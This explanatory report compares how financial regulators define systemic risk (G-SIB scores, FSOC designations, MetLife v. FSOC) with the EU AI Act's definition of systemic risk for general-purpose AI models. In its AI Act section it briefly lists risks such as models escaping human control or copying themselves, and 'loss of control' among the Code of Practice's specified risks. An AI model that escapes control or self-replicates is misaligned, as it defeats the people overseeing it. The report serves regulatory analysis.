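Banks have little hope of defeating an asset threshold in court, because they can dispute only their size. They can lobby Congress instead, and Congress raised this threshold fivefold within eight years. The threshold is also fairly hard to avoid. Regulators average a bank's assets over four quarters, so a bank gains little by selling bonds for one night in December. To stay below the threshold, it has to remain smaller or move business off its balance sheet.

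The threshold's weakness is that it treats banks of the same size alike. Silicon Valley Bank, whose deposits were almost entirely uninsured, fell below it. So would a bank of the same size with insured deposits and short-term loans, which would have been much less exposed to a run. Lowering the threshold would cover both banks. In July 2023, four months after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the federal banking regulators proposed stricter capital rules for every bank with at least $100 billion in assets. The industry strongly opposed the proposal, and the regulators did not adopt it in that form.

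A regulator can also drop the threshold and assess risk directly. According to National Law Review's *FDIC Shifts Consumer Compliance Exams Toward Legal Violations and Consumer Harm* (2026), the FDIC announced in December 2026 that it would replace a $10 billion threshold with "targeted, risk-focused criteria". That change concerns consumer protection, not systemic risk, but it involves the same tradeoff. The new criteria may fit the risk better, but a bank can't tell from its balance sheet how they apply to it.

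### Scoring the largest banks

The method for choosing global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) is based on more than size. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for banks, designed the method, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) publishes the list each November. According to *Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* (2025), five categories each count for 20 percent: size, cross-border business, interconnectedness, substitutability and complexity. The substitutability category measures how hard it would be for other banks to take over services such as payments and the safekeeping of securities.

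Thirteen indicators feed into the categories. For each one, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks:

indicator score = (bank's amount / sample total) × 10,000

A bank with 2.2 percent of the total therefore gets 220 points. The scores within a category are averaged with equal weights, except in substitutability, and the average of the five categories is the bank's overall score. An invented bank might look like this:

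| Category | Bank's average share of the sample total | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2.2% | 220 |
| Business across borders | 3.0% | 300 |
| Interconnectedness | 2.2% | 220 |
| Substitutability | 1.6% | 160 |
| Complexity | 2.8% | 280 |
| Overall score | | 236 |

This bank's score is above the cut-off of 130 points, so it is a G-SIB. The score falls between 230 and 329, which puts the bank in the second of five buckets. It must therefore hold extra capital worth 1.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier assets more heavily. If its risk-weighted assets are €600 billion, the surcharge is €9 billion.

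The score estimates how much damage the bank's failure would do, and none of the thirteen indicators measures how likely that failure is. The score is also relative, so it can rank banks but can't detect a boom across all of them. If every bank in the sample doubled its derivatives and its lending to other banks, no score would change, although the system would have become more fragile.

A bank can predict its score fairly easily, because the Basel Committee (2025) publishes the sample totals and each bank's indicators. The same information shows the bank how far it is from the next bucket and helps it to lower its score. Suppose the invented bank holds 3.6 percent of the sample's derivatives, 1.8 percent of its hard-to-value assets and 3.0 percent of its tradable securities. These average 2.8 percent, which gives a complexity score of 280. If the bank cuts its derivatives by a third shortly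 before the end of the year and rebuilds them in January, its year-end complexity score falls to 240 and its overall score falls from 236 to 228. That moves it down a bucket and reduces the surcharge from €9 billion to €6 billion.

Markus Behn and his colleagues at the European Central Bank found that systemically important banks reduced a range of activities at year-end, and that banks with more to gain from a lower score made larger reductions. Jared Berry, Akber Khan and Marcelo Rezende at the Federal Reserve found that American G-SIBs lowered their surcharges mainly by cutting derivatives in the fourth quarter. Both results fit Goodhart's law. But a bank can shed derivatives in December much more easily than it can give up its foreign branches or its payments business, so the results do not show that the whole score is meaningless. The obvious remedy is to average the indicators over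 the year, as the Fed proposed in 2023 and the Basel Committee in 2024.

The list changes slowly. On 25 November 2026 the FSB named the same 29 banks as the year before, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio (*Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát*, 2026). BNP Paribas moved up a bucket and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down one.

| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks |
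|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | Bank of Communications, BNY Mellon, BPCE, Deutsche Bank, ING, Mizuho, Morgan Stanley, MUFG, Royal Bank of Canada, Santander, Société Générale, Standard Chartered, State Street, Sumitomo Mitsui, Toronto Dominion, Wells Fargo |

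The percentages are the international ones, but the Federal Reserve sets the buffers for the American banks on the list (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*). Regulators try to keep the top bucket empty, so that any bank close to it has a reason to stop growing. According to Portfolio, changes in complexity moved the scores most in 2026. The complexity category includes derivatives, so some of the movement may reflect how banks manage their year-end figures.

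Banks on the list face other requirements besides the surcharge. Mondo Visione's *FSB Publishes 2025 G-SIB List* (2025) lists closer supervision, plans for winding up the whole group, and a minimum of "total loss-absorbing capacity". The last requirement makes banks issue bonds that the authorities can write down or turn into shares when the bank is close to failing, so that investors bear the losses rather than taxpayers. The 2025 list used figures from the end of 2024, and its surcharges take effect in January 2027. This two-year delay is reasonable for a bank whose importance changes slowly, but it makes the list useless for responding to trouble.

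Credit Suisse provides the strongest evidence on what G-SIB status achieves. It was a designated G-SIB, with the extra capital and the plans, when its depositors fled in March 2023. The Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by UBS, backed by public guarantees, instead of using the plan to wind the bank up. Holders of some of its loss-absorbing bonds lost about 16 billion Swiss francs, so private investors bore part of the cost. The G-SIB method had identified the right bank, but the authorities didn't trust the plan enough to use it in a panic.

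### FSOC's power to name a company

AIG was an insurer, so a threshold or score for banks would not have covered it. Congress gave the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) the power to place such companies under Federal Reserve supervision. According to the council's notice in the Federal Register (2026), it can do so if "material financial distress" at the company could threaten the financial stability of the United States. It can also do so if the nature, size, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of the company's activities could pose such a threat, even if the company is healthy.

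Designating a company requires the votes of two-thirds of the council's voting members then serving, or seven votes when all ten seats are filled. The Treasury secretary, who chairs the council, must vote in favor and so has a veto. The Act lists ten factors that the council must consider, including leverage, short-term debt, links to other large firms, and how closely other regulators already watch the company. Congress did not assign weights to the factors or set a score at which a company qualifies.

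The council has named four companies. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that only MetLife sued.

| Company | Designated | How the designation ended |
|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | The council lifted it in September 2017, after AIG had shrunk |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | The council lifted it in June 2016, after General Electric had sold most of the business |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | The council lifted it in October 2018 |
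| MetLife | December 2014 | A federal judge struck it down in March 2016 |

GE Capital is the strongest example in favor of the designation power. It had relied heavily on short-term borrowing, and it left the Fed's supervision by becoming much smaller and funding itself more safely, which is the kind of avoidance regulators want. It is unclear how much of this change the designation caused, because General Electric also had commercial reasons to get out of finance. Prudential had not shrunk in the same way, so it was released more because the council changed its view than because the company changed. No non-bank company has been under designation since Prudential's release.

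### MetLife v. FSOC

MetLife was the largest life insurer in the United States. In July 2013 the council told the company that it was being considered for designation. Over the next year, council staff met MetLife's representatives 12 times, and MetLife submitted more than 21,000 pages. In December 2014 the council voted 9 to 1 to designate MetLife because distress at the company could threaten financial stability. In the council's view, firms that had dealings with MetLife could lose money, and MetLife could have to sell assets quickly, which would disrupt markets.

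MetLife first argued that it was not eligible for designation. The law covers only companies "predominantly engaged" in finance, meaning at least 85 percent of their revenue or assets must come from financial activities. More than 30 percent of MetLife's assets were abroad, and it argued that foreign insurance did not count. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Judge Rosemary Collyer (2016) rejected that argument. The council had pointed out that in 2000 MetLife told the Federal Reserve that the vast majority of its subsidiaries were engaged in financial activities.

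The Act let the judge overturn the designation only if it was "arbitrary and capricious", not merely because she would have decided differently. An agency usually wins under this standard if it has looked at the relevant facts and given a sensible explanation, but the council lost on two grounds.

One was that the council had broken with its own guidance without admitting it. In 2012 the council had sorted the ten statutory factors into six groups. Three of the groups (leverage, liquidity risk and existing regulation) were meant to assess how vulnerable a company was to distress. For MetLife, the council assumed distress and examined only its consequences. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supported MetLife in the case, complained that the council never considered how plausible such distress was.

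The council can fairly reply that Congress asked whether distress at a company "could pose a threat", which can be read as assuming the distress and asking only what would follow. The G-SIB score rests on the same assumption. But Congress also told the council to weigh a company's leverage and short-term debt, which are good indicators of its chance of failing. Collyer did not need to decide which reading was right. She held that an agency may change its interpretation if it explains why, and that the council had changed its interpretation while insisting that it had not.

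She found a second unexplained change in the council's definition of a threat. The 2012 guidance defined a threat as an impairment of financial markets severe enough to significantly damage the broader economy. Losses at other firms counted if they were large enough to "materially impair" those firms. The council concluded that firms exposed to MetLife could suffer significant losses, which is a weaker claim. If MetLife's failure cost fifty banks $1 billion each, and each bank had $20 billion of capital, the total loss would be $50 billion and every bank would still be sound.

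The other ground was that the council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. Collyer applied the reasoning of *Michigan v. Environmental Protection Agency*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the agency acted unreasonably when it decided to regulate power plants without considering the cost. The law firm Dechert explained that a council that ignores costs can't know whether a designation does more harm than good.

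Cost is not among the ten factors, however. Jacob Lew, then Treasury secretary, objected that the court had "imposed new requirements that Congress never enacted", as Shearman's *US Financial Stability Oversight Council Files Appeal to Metlife Decision* (2016) reports. The Federal Reserve had also not yet written its rules for designated insurers, so nobody could say what they would cost. MetLife thought this made the designation premature, but the council thought the Act plainly allowed it to designate a company before the rules were written.

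The council had to estimate how likely a company was to fail only because it had earlier promised to. It could openly withdraw that promise, so the case did not establish that a regulator must always make such an estimate. The ruling on cost reaches further, because that requirement comes from general administrative law and new guidance can't remove it. But a single trial judge made the ruling, and other judges need not follow it. The government appealed, then dropped the appeal in 2018 under a new administration, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*, so no higher court decided either question.

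### Predictability, avoidance and lawsuits

| | Asset threshold | G-SIB score | FSOC designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a firm predict the outcome? | Yes, from its own balance sheet | Closely, using published totals | Poorly, because the factors have no weights |
| Can it escape without becoming safer? | To some extent, by moving business elsewhere | To some extent, by trimming indicators at year-end | Not easily, because the council can examine the whole company |
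| What can it dispute in court? | Almost nothing | Little beyond the arithmetic | The reasoning, the evidence and the treatment of costs |

A firm that knows exactly how regulators will classify it also knows what to change to be classified differently. FSOC can see through a year-end trick, but it has to explain its judgement, and the company can attack each step of the explanation. Thresholds are easier to defend in court partly because legislators and an international committee made the controversial choices, such as setting the line at $250 billion and giving complexity a fifth of the score, for all banks at once, before any particular bank was involved. FSOC has to make the equivalent choices when a particular company with good lawyers is already involved.

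A rule that is easy to defend in court can still be inaccurate. The $50 billion threshold was almost immune to lawsuits, yet nearly everyone came to think it was wrong. MetLife's court victory also doesn't prove that the company was harmless, because the judge ruled on how the council reached its decision.

Thresholds and designations also work together. In its 2012 process, FSOC first used numerical thresholds to pick out companies for closer study. This is sensible because a test that is easy to apply but imprecise does little harm when it only starts an investigation, and the council can keep its judgement for the few companies that remain.

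### Guidance from 2019 to 2026

The council has rewritten its approach with each change of administration since the MetLife case. In 2019, under the first Trump administration, it promised to start with risky activities and to consider a single company only if that approach failed. It also promised to assess how likely the company was to get into distress, and to designate it only if the benefits justified the costs. In 2023, under the Biden administration, it dropped all three promises. In March 2026 it proposed to bring them back.

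| | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities before companies | Yes | No fixed order | Yes |
| Likelihood of distress | Part of the analysis | Not part of it | Part of the analysis |
| Cost-benefit test | Yes | No | Yes |
| What counts as a "threat" | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial impairment of the system's ability to support the economy | Severe damage to the economy |

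The best argument for the 2023 version is that regulators are bad at forecasting which firms will fail. A company may look safe only because of a boom. The council also wanted to be free to respond to any threat, whatever its source, without first proving that another approach had failed. But companies would find it hard to tell what could get them designated, and the council would risk losing in court again over costs. Neither the 2019 nor the 2023 version has been tested, because the council has not designated any company since MetLife.

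The council now proposes to estimate the likelihood of distress with methods such as distance to default, which uses share prices to judge how close a company is to owing more than it owns. The estimate would assume a weak economy and general stress in the industry, which partly corrects for distress looking less likely during a boom. The council states that it would not have to find distress "reasonably likely" and would instead use the estimate to calculate benefits.

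The result of that calculation depends heavily on the estimated chance of failure. Suppose that a company's failure would cost the economy $500 billion, that the chance of failure is 0.4 percent a year, and that the Fed's supervision would halve it. The expected benefit is $1 billion a year, so supervision is worthwhile if it costs $600 million. If the true chance is 0.2 percent, the benefit is only $500 million and the designation fails the test. No available method can reliably tell 0.4 percent from 0.2 percent for a company that has never failed. The council accepts in the Federal Register that the effects of such policy are hard to quantify because they depend on rare events and on how people react. It would use ranges and also consider effects it can't quantify, which reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure but again leaves a great deal to judgement.

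The test still has some value because it would make the council explain how supervision by the Fed would reduce the danger. The council could not have done this for MetLife while the Fed had no rules for insurers. A company with a very small chance of failure and heavy compliance costs could also fairly argue that the council should not designate it. The risk is that the council would undervalue preventing a crisis, because that benefit is less certain and harder to count than compliance costs.

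The proposal also gives companies a new way to avoid designation. Before designating a company, the council would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to remove the threat, and it generally expects them to finish within 180 days. For a slow problem, this could be better than designation because it addresses the problem directly. Goldman Sachs first demanded collateral from AIG fourteen months before the rescue, so there would have been time for this process if the council had existed and had known about the problem. A run would not leave enough time, but the council would keep a separate power to act in an emergency.

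The council would also consider risks to "economic growth and economic security", defining economic security as the country's ability to preserve fiscal capacity, productive dynamism, and access to critical resources and markets. Overly heavy rules can make credit scarce, and financial stability matters mainly because the rest of the economy depends on finance. But if a regulation that slows growth can itself be a risk to financial stability, the same concept could justify either tightening a rule or repealing it. The proposal therefore widens what the council may treat as a risk, while narrowing what may lead to a designation. A "risk" must be able to do "significant" damage to the economy, whereas a "threat" must be able to do "severe" damage, and the council asks the public what criteria it should use for "severe".

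### Companies or activities

The case for regulating activities is strongest when many firms do the same thing. In the British pension crisis, no single fund was big enough to designate, but together the funds had borrowed so much against government bonds that their sales could stop the market from functioning. A rule on how much any such fund may borrow deals with this, while designating one fund would not. The council adds that when it burdens only one company, business can move to competitors for reasons unrelated to efficiency, and the risk moves with it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to look at practices across markets "rather than single out individual firms", as quoted in ABA Banking Journal's *FSOC proposes new guidelines for determining nonbank risks to financial stability* (2026).

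AIG is a counterexample to the idea that an activity can be regulated the same way at every firm. Selling credit default swaps was especially dangerous at AIG because the company had sold so many without the cash to meet its obligations. A uniform rule strict enough for AIG would have been needlessly strict for a firm with a hundredth of the business. Asking existing regulators to act first also depends on those regulators being competent and willing, and AIG's regulators did not know how much the company might owe.

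Under the proposal, the council would first analyse what could trigger a risk, how the damage could spread, what it would do to the financial system, and whether it could seriously hurt the economy. It would then work with the responsible agencies, mostly through informal, private discussions. It has little power to compel these agencies. A new procedure would let it notify an agency in writing and request a reply by a deadline, and it can also publish nonbinding recommendations. The council concedes that starting with activities and carrying out a cost-benefit analysis may delay action where designation would work better, and calls this delay the main economic cost of its proposal.

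The delay would matter less if designation were still a credible last resort, because agencies and companies would then have a reason to cooperate, but at present it hardly is one. Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission and votes on the council, called non-bank designation "misguided from the start" in remarks published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog as *SEC Chair Speaks on Potential Revisions to FSOC’s Non-Bank Designation Guidance* (2025). He fears that an activist council could use it to punish companies that do not share its agenda. The worry has some basis, since the Act gives the council wide discretion and the members change with the president. It is also a reason to have clear criteria and court review, and MetLife benefited from court review.

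The council voted unanimously on 25 March 2026 to publish the proposal (U.S. Treasury, 2026) and took comments until 14 May. It was still working on a final version in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026). The council appears not to have issued a final version by early December, so the 2023 guidance remains in place, though the council has said it wants to replace it.

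## What does EU law mean by systemic risk in AI?

Financial authorities decide which banks, insurers and funds are systemic in a financial system that has broken down before. The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies the term "systemic risk" to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many distinct tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, so the definition determines what they have to look for.

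The term entered the Act late. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI products mainly by their use, with strict rules for areas such as healthcare and the courts. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, during the negotiations. A model that can draft a contract, write software and explain a diagnosis has no single use, so it did not fit the scheme. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) reports that negotiators first talked of "foundation models" and "frontier models", then settled on "general-purpose AI models". They added systemic risk as a flexible benchmark for imposing extra duties on some of these models. Researchers rarely used even the term "general-purpose AI" before the Act, according to *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* (Khutsishvili, 2025). As in finance, policymakers introduced the vocabulary before there was a theory behind it.

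### The definition phrase by phrase

Article 3(65) of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market" because of the models' reach or because they harm, or could reasonably be expected to harm, fundamental rights, safety, public health, public security or "society as a whole". It must also be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that a risk has to meet all of these conditions, so a model's high-impact capabilities are not enough by themselves.

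Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition does not refer to a model's impact. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its developer used more than a set amount of computation to train it. The standard is relative, like the score for global banks. If competitors release much better models, a model that was among the most advanced may no longer qualify, even if its flaws and customers are the same. Hacker and colleagues call this a moving target, and add that if progress stalls and dozens of models perform about equally well, it becomes unclear which ones are the "most advanced".

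The legal scholar Theodoros Karathanasis finds the wording ambiguous and repetitive, according to *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, Chair AI Regulation's summary of his 2025 paper. "High-impact" describes what a model can do and "significant impact" describes the effect on the market, but the two are easy to confuse. He asks whether providers will exploit the ambiguity. A provider might, for example, concede that a risk is significant but deny that it is "systemic".

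The reference to the Union market is odd in a definition that also covers fundamental rights. It may come from the Act's legal basis, a treaty article that allows the EU to pass laws harmonising the internal market. On a narrow reading, harm that doesn't disturb trade would not count, so the definition could exclude a chatbot that seriously damaged democracy by misleading voters in a local election but had almost no effect on commerce. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broad reading, in which the market is a legal construction that includes the rights EU law protects. They accept that the wording doesn't settle which reading is correct, and would like legislators to delete the reference to the market.

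In practice the condition may exclude little, because a lawyer can find a market effect in most large harms. Hacker and colleagues themselves find one in discrimination. If employers use biased software, some workers don't get the jobs that suit them best, which makes the labour market less efficient.

The value chain consists of the companies that build on a model and the customers who use what they build. If a provider licenses its model to 500 software firms, and each sells to 200 businesses, a flaw in the model can reach 100,000 businesses. The idea of a risk spreading across the value chain fits this kind of flaw better than it fits a weapon. A pathogen made with a model's help spreads from person to person, not through the products built on the model. The definition covers that danger only if the dangerous capability is treated as what spreads, since it passes to every product that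 includes the model.

None of these phrases identifies the system that might break down. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, points out that "systemic" could mean that a risk comes from a technological system or that it threatens a system society depends on. Palumbo thinks that the Act covers both but that only the threat to society justifies a separate legal category. Ordinary risks can also come from technological systems, and the law already had ways to deal with them.

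The Act's introductory recitals, which guide interpretation but impose no duties, give examples of systemic risk. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes Recital 110, whose examples include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The recital then lists dangers that international bodies have identified, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, models that escape human control or copy themselves, and harmful bias. The last item, the risk that one event sets off "a chain reaction" affecting a whole city or a whole field of activity, is the closest to the financial meaning. Schwarcz defines systemic risk by a chain of failures or losses, while the recital includes a chain reaction as one example among many.

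### What "specific" could mean

The definition's scope depends mainly on the meaning of "specific". Hacker and colleagues identify three possible readings, which can be called category, level and presence.

On the category reading, a type of risk counts as systemic only if less advanced models don't pose it at all. Almost nothing would qualify, because older models can already give some help to people planning cyberattacks, disinformation or bioterrorism.

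The level reading starts from Article 3(2), which defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. On this reading, a risk counts if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. Suppose that a group's chance of producing a biological weapon is 1 in 1,000 without AI, 1.1 in 1,000 with an older model and 3 in 1,000 with the newest one. Both models pose the same type of risk, but the newest one adds 20 times as much.

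On the presence reading, a risk qualifies if the most advanced models have the capability that causes it, even if many other models have that capability too. Writing fluent text is such a capability, so most of the harm that fluent text can do would qualify.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer the presence reading but conclude that the level reading prevails. Recital 110 states that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities, which implies that systemic risk is a matter of degree. The Commission's guidelines also treat high-impact capabilities as particular to the most advanced models, not as generic abilities such as producing text.

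Help with biological weapons passes the level test if the newest models give attackers much more help than older ones. Researchers can in principle check this with experiments that compare how far people get with each model.

The evidence on discrimination is mixed. Some research finds that larger models with suitable training show less explicit bias, but implicit bias seems to grow with size in at least two model families, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT. Hacker and colleagues still conclude that large-scale discrimination counts as a systemic risk, partly because people use the most advanced models for more purposes and trust them more. This part of their argument is weaker, because wide use is a matter of reach, which the definition mentions separately, and an older, cheaper model may have more users than the best one.

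False output (hallucination) is harder to fit into the definition, because newer models generally produce less of it. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found a rate of 40 percent for GPT-3.5 and 29 percent for the more advanced GPT-4. Those models are now old, but the direction of the change matters more here than the exact rates. The total harm could still rise if better models make their errors more convincing. If users act on one in ten of the older model's false answers and one in five of the newer model's, then out of 100 answers, the older model misleads them 4 times and the newer one 5.8 times. Hacker and colleagues accept that this argument leaves at best "a narrow road" to treating hallucination as a systemic risk, because the effect depends on how each product presents its answers.

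| Reading of "specific" | Help with biological weapons | Large-scale discrimination | False output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category: only the most advanced models pose the risk | No, if older models help at all | No | No |
| Level: the risk is much greater in the most advanced models | Yes, if they help attackers much more | Disputed | Doubtful |
| Presence: the most advanced models have the capability | Yes | Yes | Yes |

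On the level reading, a risk that is equally high in old and new models doesn't count as systemic, however severe it is. Hacker and colleagues give the example of image models that produce fake nude pictures of real people, a form of sexual abuse that doesn't require an advanced model. They propose that the Act define systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models and state separately which models the duties cover. Legislators could then limit the duties to large models, to spare small companies or concentrate enforcement, without implying that other models are safe. American law treats banks in roughly this way. The $250 billion threshold determines which banks automatically face the stricter rules, but it doesn't imply that a bank below it can't cause a panic.

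### The Digital Services Act

The EU had already used the term in the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, without defining it. The DSA applies its rules on systemic risk to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these companies must assess four kinds of risk:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
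- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

This list makes two of the three test cases easier. Its passage on fundamental rights explicitly covers discrimination by referring to the right to non-discrimination in the EU's Charter. The list also covers false output about candidates or voting procedures as a danger to elections, and false statements about individuals as a danger to their rights. The company doesn't have to show that the risk is specific to the most advanced platforms or that it affects the market. Hacker and colleagues therefore think the older law identifies systemic risk better than the newer one.

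However, the DSA covers AI only when it is part of a very large platform or search engine, so a chatbot that people use on its own website falls outside the DSA unless the site itself qualifies. Critics also complain that the DSA lists systemic risks without a core definition, which leaves the term's meaning to political pressure and to negotiation with the platforms. And the list doesn't explain when a common harm becomes systemic. Every large platform carries some illegal content, and the four categories don't specify how much of it amounts to a systemic risk.

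Palumbo thinks the two laws differ less than their wording suggests. The DSA's list is open, so companies may have to consider risks that aren't on it. The phrase "society as a whole" in the AI Act's definition is broad enough to cover almost anything, even though the definition looks closed. Both laws also rest on the same treaty power over the internal market, although only the AI Act mentions the market in connection with systemic risk. Legislators expected the laws to overlap. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a platform that builds an AI model into its service and meets its DSA duties is presumed to have met the corresponding AI duties too, unless significant new risks appear.

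### How the Code of Practice fills in the definition

Most of the practical content comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a chapter of the voluntary code for general-purpose AI that the Commission released that July. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Providers that sign and follow the code are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. Appendix 1 of the chapter explains systemic risk in several layers.

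| Part of Appendix 1 | Contents |
|---|---|
| Types of risk | Risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole |
| Essential attributes | Specific to high-impact capabilities; significant impact on the market; able to spread at scale |
| Contributing characteristics | Grows with capability; grows with reach; develops quickly; compounds; is hard to reverse; has an asymmetric impact, so that a few people or events can harm many |
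| Specified risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |

The essential attributes repeat the legal definition. The contributing characteristics are more informative, because an assessor can ask how quickly a harm would develop and whether anyone could undo it. Compounding, one of these characteristics, resembles contagion between banks. But a risk doesn't need to compound to qualify as systemic, whereas most economists would hesitate to call a bank's failure systemic if the damage didn't spread beyond that bank.

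Signatories must always address the four specified risks. They must also look for others by compiling a list from the five types, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. The main dispute over the appendix was about fundamental rights, which are among the five types but not the four specified risks. Some participants in the drafting wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers to society, while others wanted equal attention for harms that already affect many people, such as discrimination. According to Carey, the third draft placed risks to fundamental rights among those that providers could consider, separate from those they had to address.

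Hacker and colleagues regard the final text as a compromise that leaves a gap. The appendix mentions discrimination and hallucination among the model tendencies that can contribute to a systemic risk. A provider may identify discrimination as a systemic risk through its own assessment, but nothing guarantees that it will. The AI company Hugging Face had made a related objection to the first draft, warning in its *EU AI Act* comments that the chosen categories would absorb so much effort that risks with better recent evidence would go "under-resourced".

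The best argument for the four specified risks is that they fit the legal definition. On the level reading, a risk has to grow with capability, and a model that is better at biology or at finding flaws in software is more useful to an attacker. Discrimination depends more on how a customer uses a model. A model that is harmless when it summarises meetings may be unfair when it ranks job applicants, and its provider may never see the applications. Other EU rules, including the AI Act's own rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, also protect fundamental rights.

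That defence is incomplete because, as Hacker and colleagues note, many ordinary chatbots fall outside the high-risk uses, so false output from them could escape both sets of rules. The four specified risks are also a narrow selection of those researchers have discussed. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 86 academic works and found 13 categories of systemic risk, including environmental damage, economic disruption and the concentration of power. They didn't judge how plausible these risks were, so their review shows how broadly the term can be used but doesn't establish how many dangers a law should cover.

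### Who decides what counts

Carey also argues that the AI Act "institutionalises" uncertainty, meaning it makes uncertainty a lasting part of the law instead of resolving it. Regulators who rely on risk usually ask scientists where the danger begins. Scientists can't yet say for advanced AI models, so the Act compares new models with the best existing ones and lets the Commission adjust the criteria later. Each adjustment is again based on existing models. In Carey's view, the law therefore keeps postponing the decision about which dangers it is meant to prevent.

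He compares this with EU rules on fishing nets, which set the mesh size so that small fish could escape. The rules relied on a scientific claim that researchers later questioned, because catching the larger fish removed those most likely to produce large offspring. The comparison supports Carey's point about relying on unsettled science, but it also shows the danger of a precise rule, which is harder to correct than an open definition.

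Carey also argues that the Act leaves much of the definition to the companies it regulates. Providers evaluate their own models, and they were among the more than a thousand participants who helped draft the code. They have the necessary expertise, but also a reason to favour risks that technical tests can measure. A provider can count the hacking exercises its model completes, but it has no comparable test for the health of democratic debate.

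The final code weakens part of this criticism, which Carey aimed mainly at the drafts. It lists four risks that signatories must address, so the term now has some definite meaning for them. His point about delegation is stronger, because the four risks appear in a voluntary code, not in the Act, and the provider still largely decides whether anything else qualifies. But the Commission supervises these duties and can enforce them, so the provider's decision isn't final.

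Carey also criticizes the code's safety chapter for applying only to providers of models. A model has to be built into a system, such as an app with an interface, before people can use it. If a company builds a chatbot for lonely teenagers on a model with systemic risk, any harm would occur in the company's product. But the company would have few duties beyond transparency unless the chatbot fell into one of the Act's high-risk categories. Carey sees no easy solution, since heavier duties for every such company would burden small firms and spread responsibility among thousands of them.

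Palumbo's constitutional worry is that companies managing systemic risk weigh public security and civic discourse against people's rights, and those values are politically contested. In the 1958 *Meroni* judgment, the EU's highest court limited the powers that EU institutions may delegate to private bodies, and later judges and scholars have taken it to reserve political choices for the legislature. Palumbo asks whether risk management under the two laws exceeds these limits. There is also a rule-of-law problem, because if a company, after informal talks with the Commission, restricts what people can do, those people may not be able to tell whose decision it was or whom to challenge in court.

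The worry is more convincing for platforms than for AI models. Palumbo's clearest example is a platform that removes lawful posts because it considers them disinformation. Deciding what counts as disinformation during an election is a political judgement, but few people object in principle when a company stops its model from explaining how to make nerve gas. Palumbo's argument applies most strongly to harmful manipulation among the four specified risks, because people disagree about what separates manipulation from persuasion. Palumbo leaves the legality of the arrangement to further research.

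Defenders of an open term can cite the Act's own history. Legislators began with a scheme based on particular uses of AI, and ChatGPT made it incomplete within two years. A closed list of dangers adopted in its place in 2023 would probably have missed some of the risks that matter now. Financial regulators want broad definitions for the same reason. Khutsishvili likewise recommends treating legal categories as provisional and revising them regularly with advice from several disciplines.

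But she means this as a criticism of the Act, which she considers too rigid, while Carey considers it too vague. Both have a point, because they are looking at different parts of the definition. It is very open about the harm, which can be almost anything that affects society, but much stricter about the source, which must be the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Khutsishvili objects that limiting the source in this way treats risk as a technical property of a model, when much depends on who uses the model and who supervises them. The Commission can update the technical criteria for identifying such models by itself, but only legislators can change Article 3(65). Leaving the harm open is a reasonable response to fast-changing technology, but the pace of change does less to justify fixing the source in advance.

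### The comparison with finance

Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently from finance. In Whelan's example of three banks, Bank A was not unusual in itself, but its losses ruined B and C because they had lent to it. A bank that had almost no dealings with anyone would not endanger the system. The AI Act instead attaches systemic risk to what one model can do. Palumbo notes that a model's provider can create systemic risk even with few customers, because of the model's capabilities.

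Hacker and colleagues consider this a mistake, since research in finance and other fields has concentrated on how the parts of a system interact. They describe four levels at which AI could cause systemic harm:

- Many organisations rely on one model, and it fails.
- Several models fail together because they have similar training data or designs.
- A platform amplifies what a model produces.
- Public institutions or banks build a model into important decisions.

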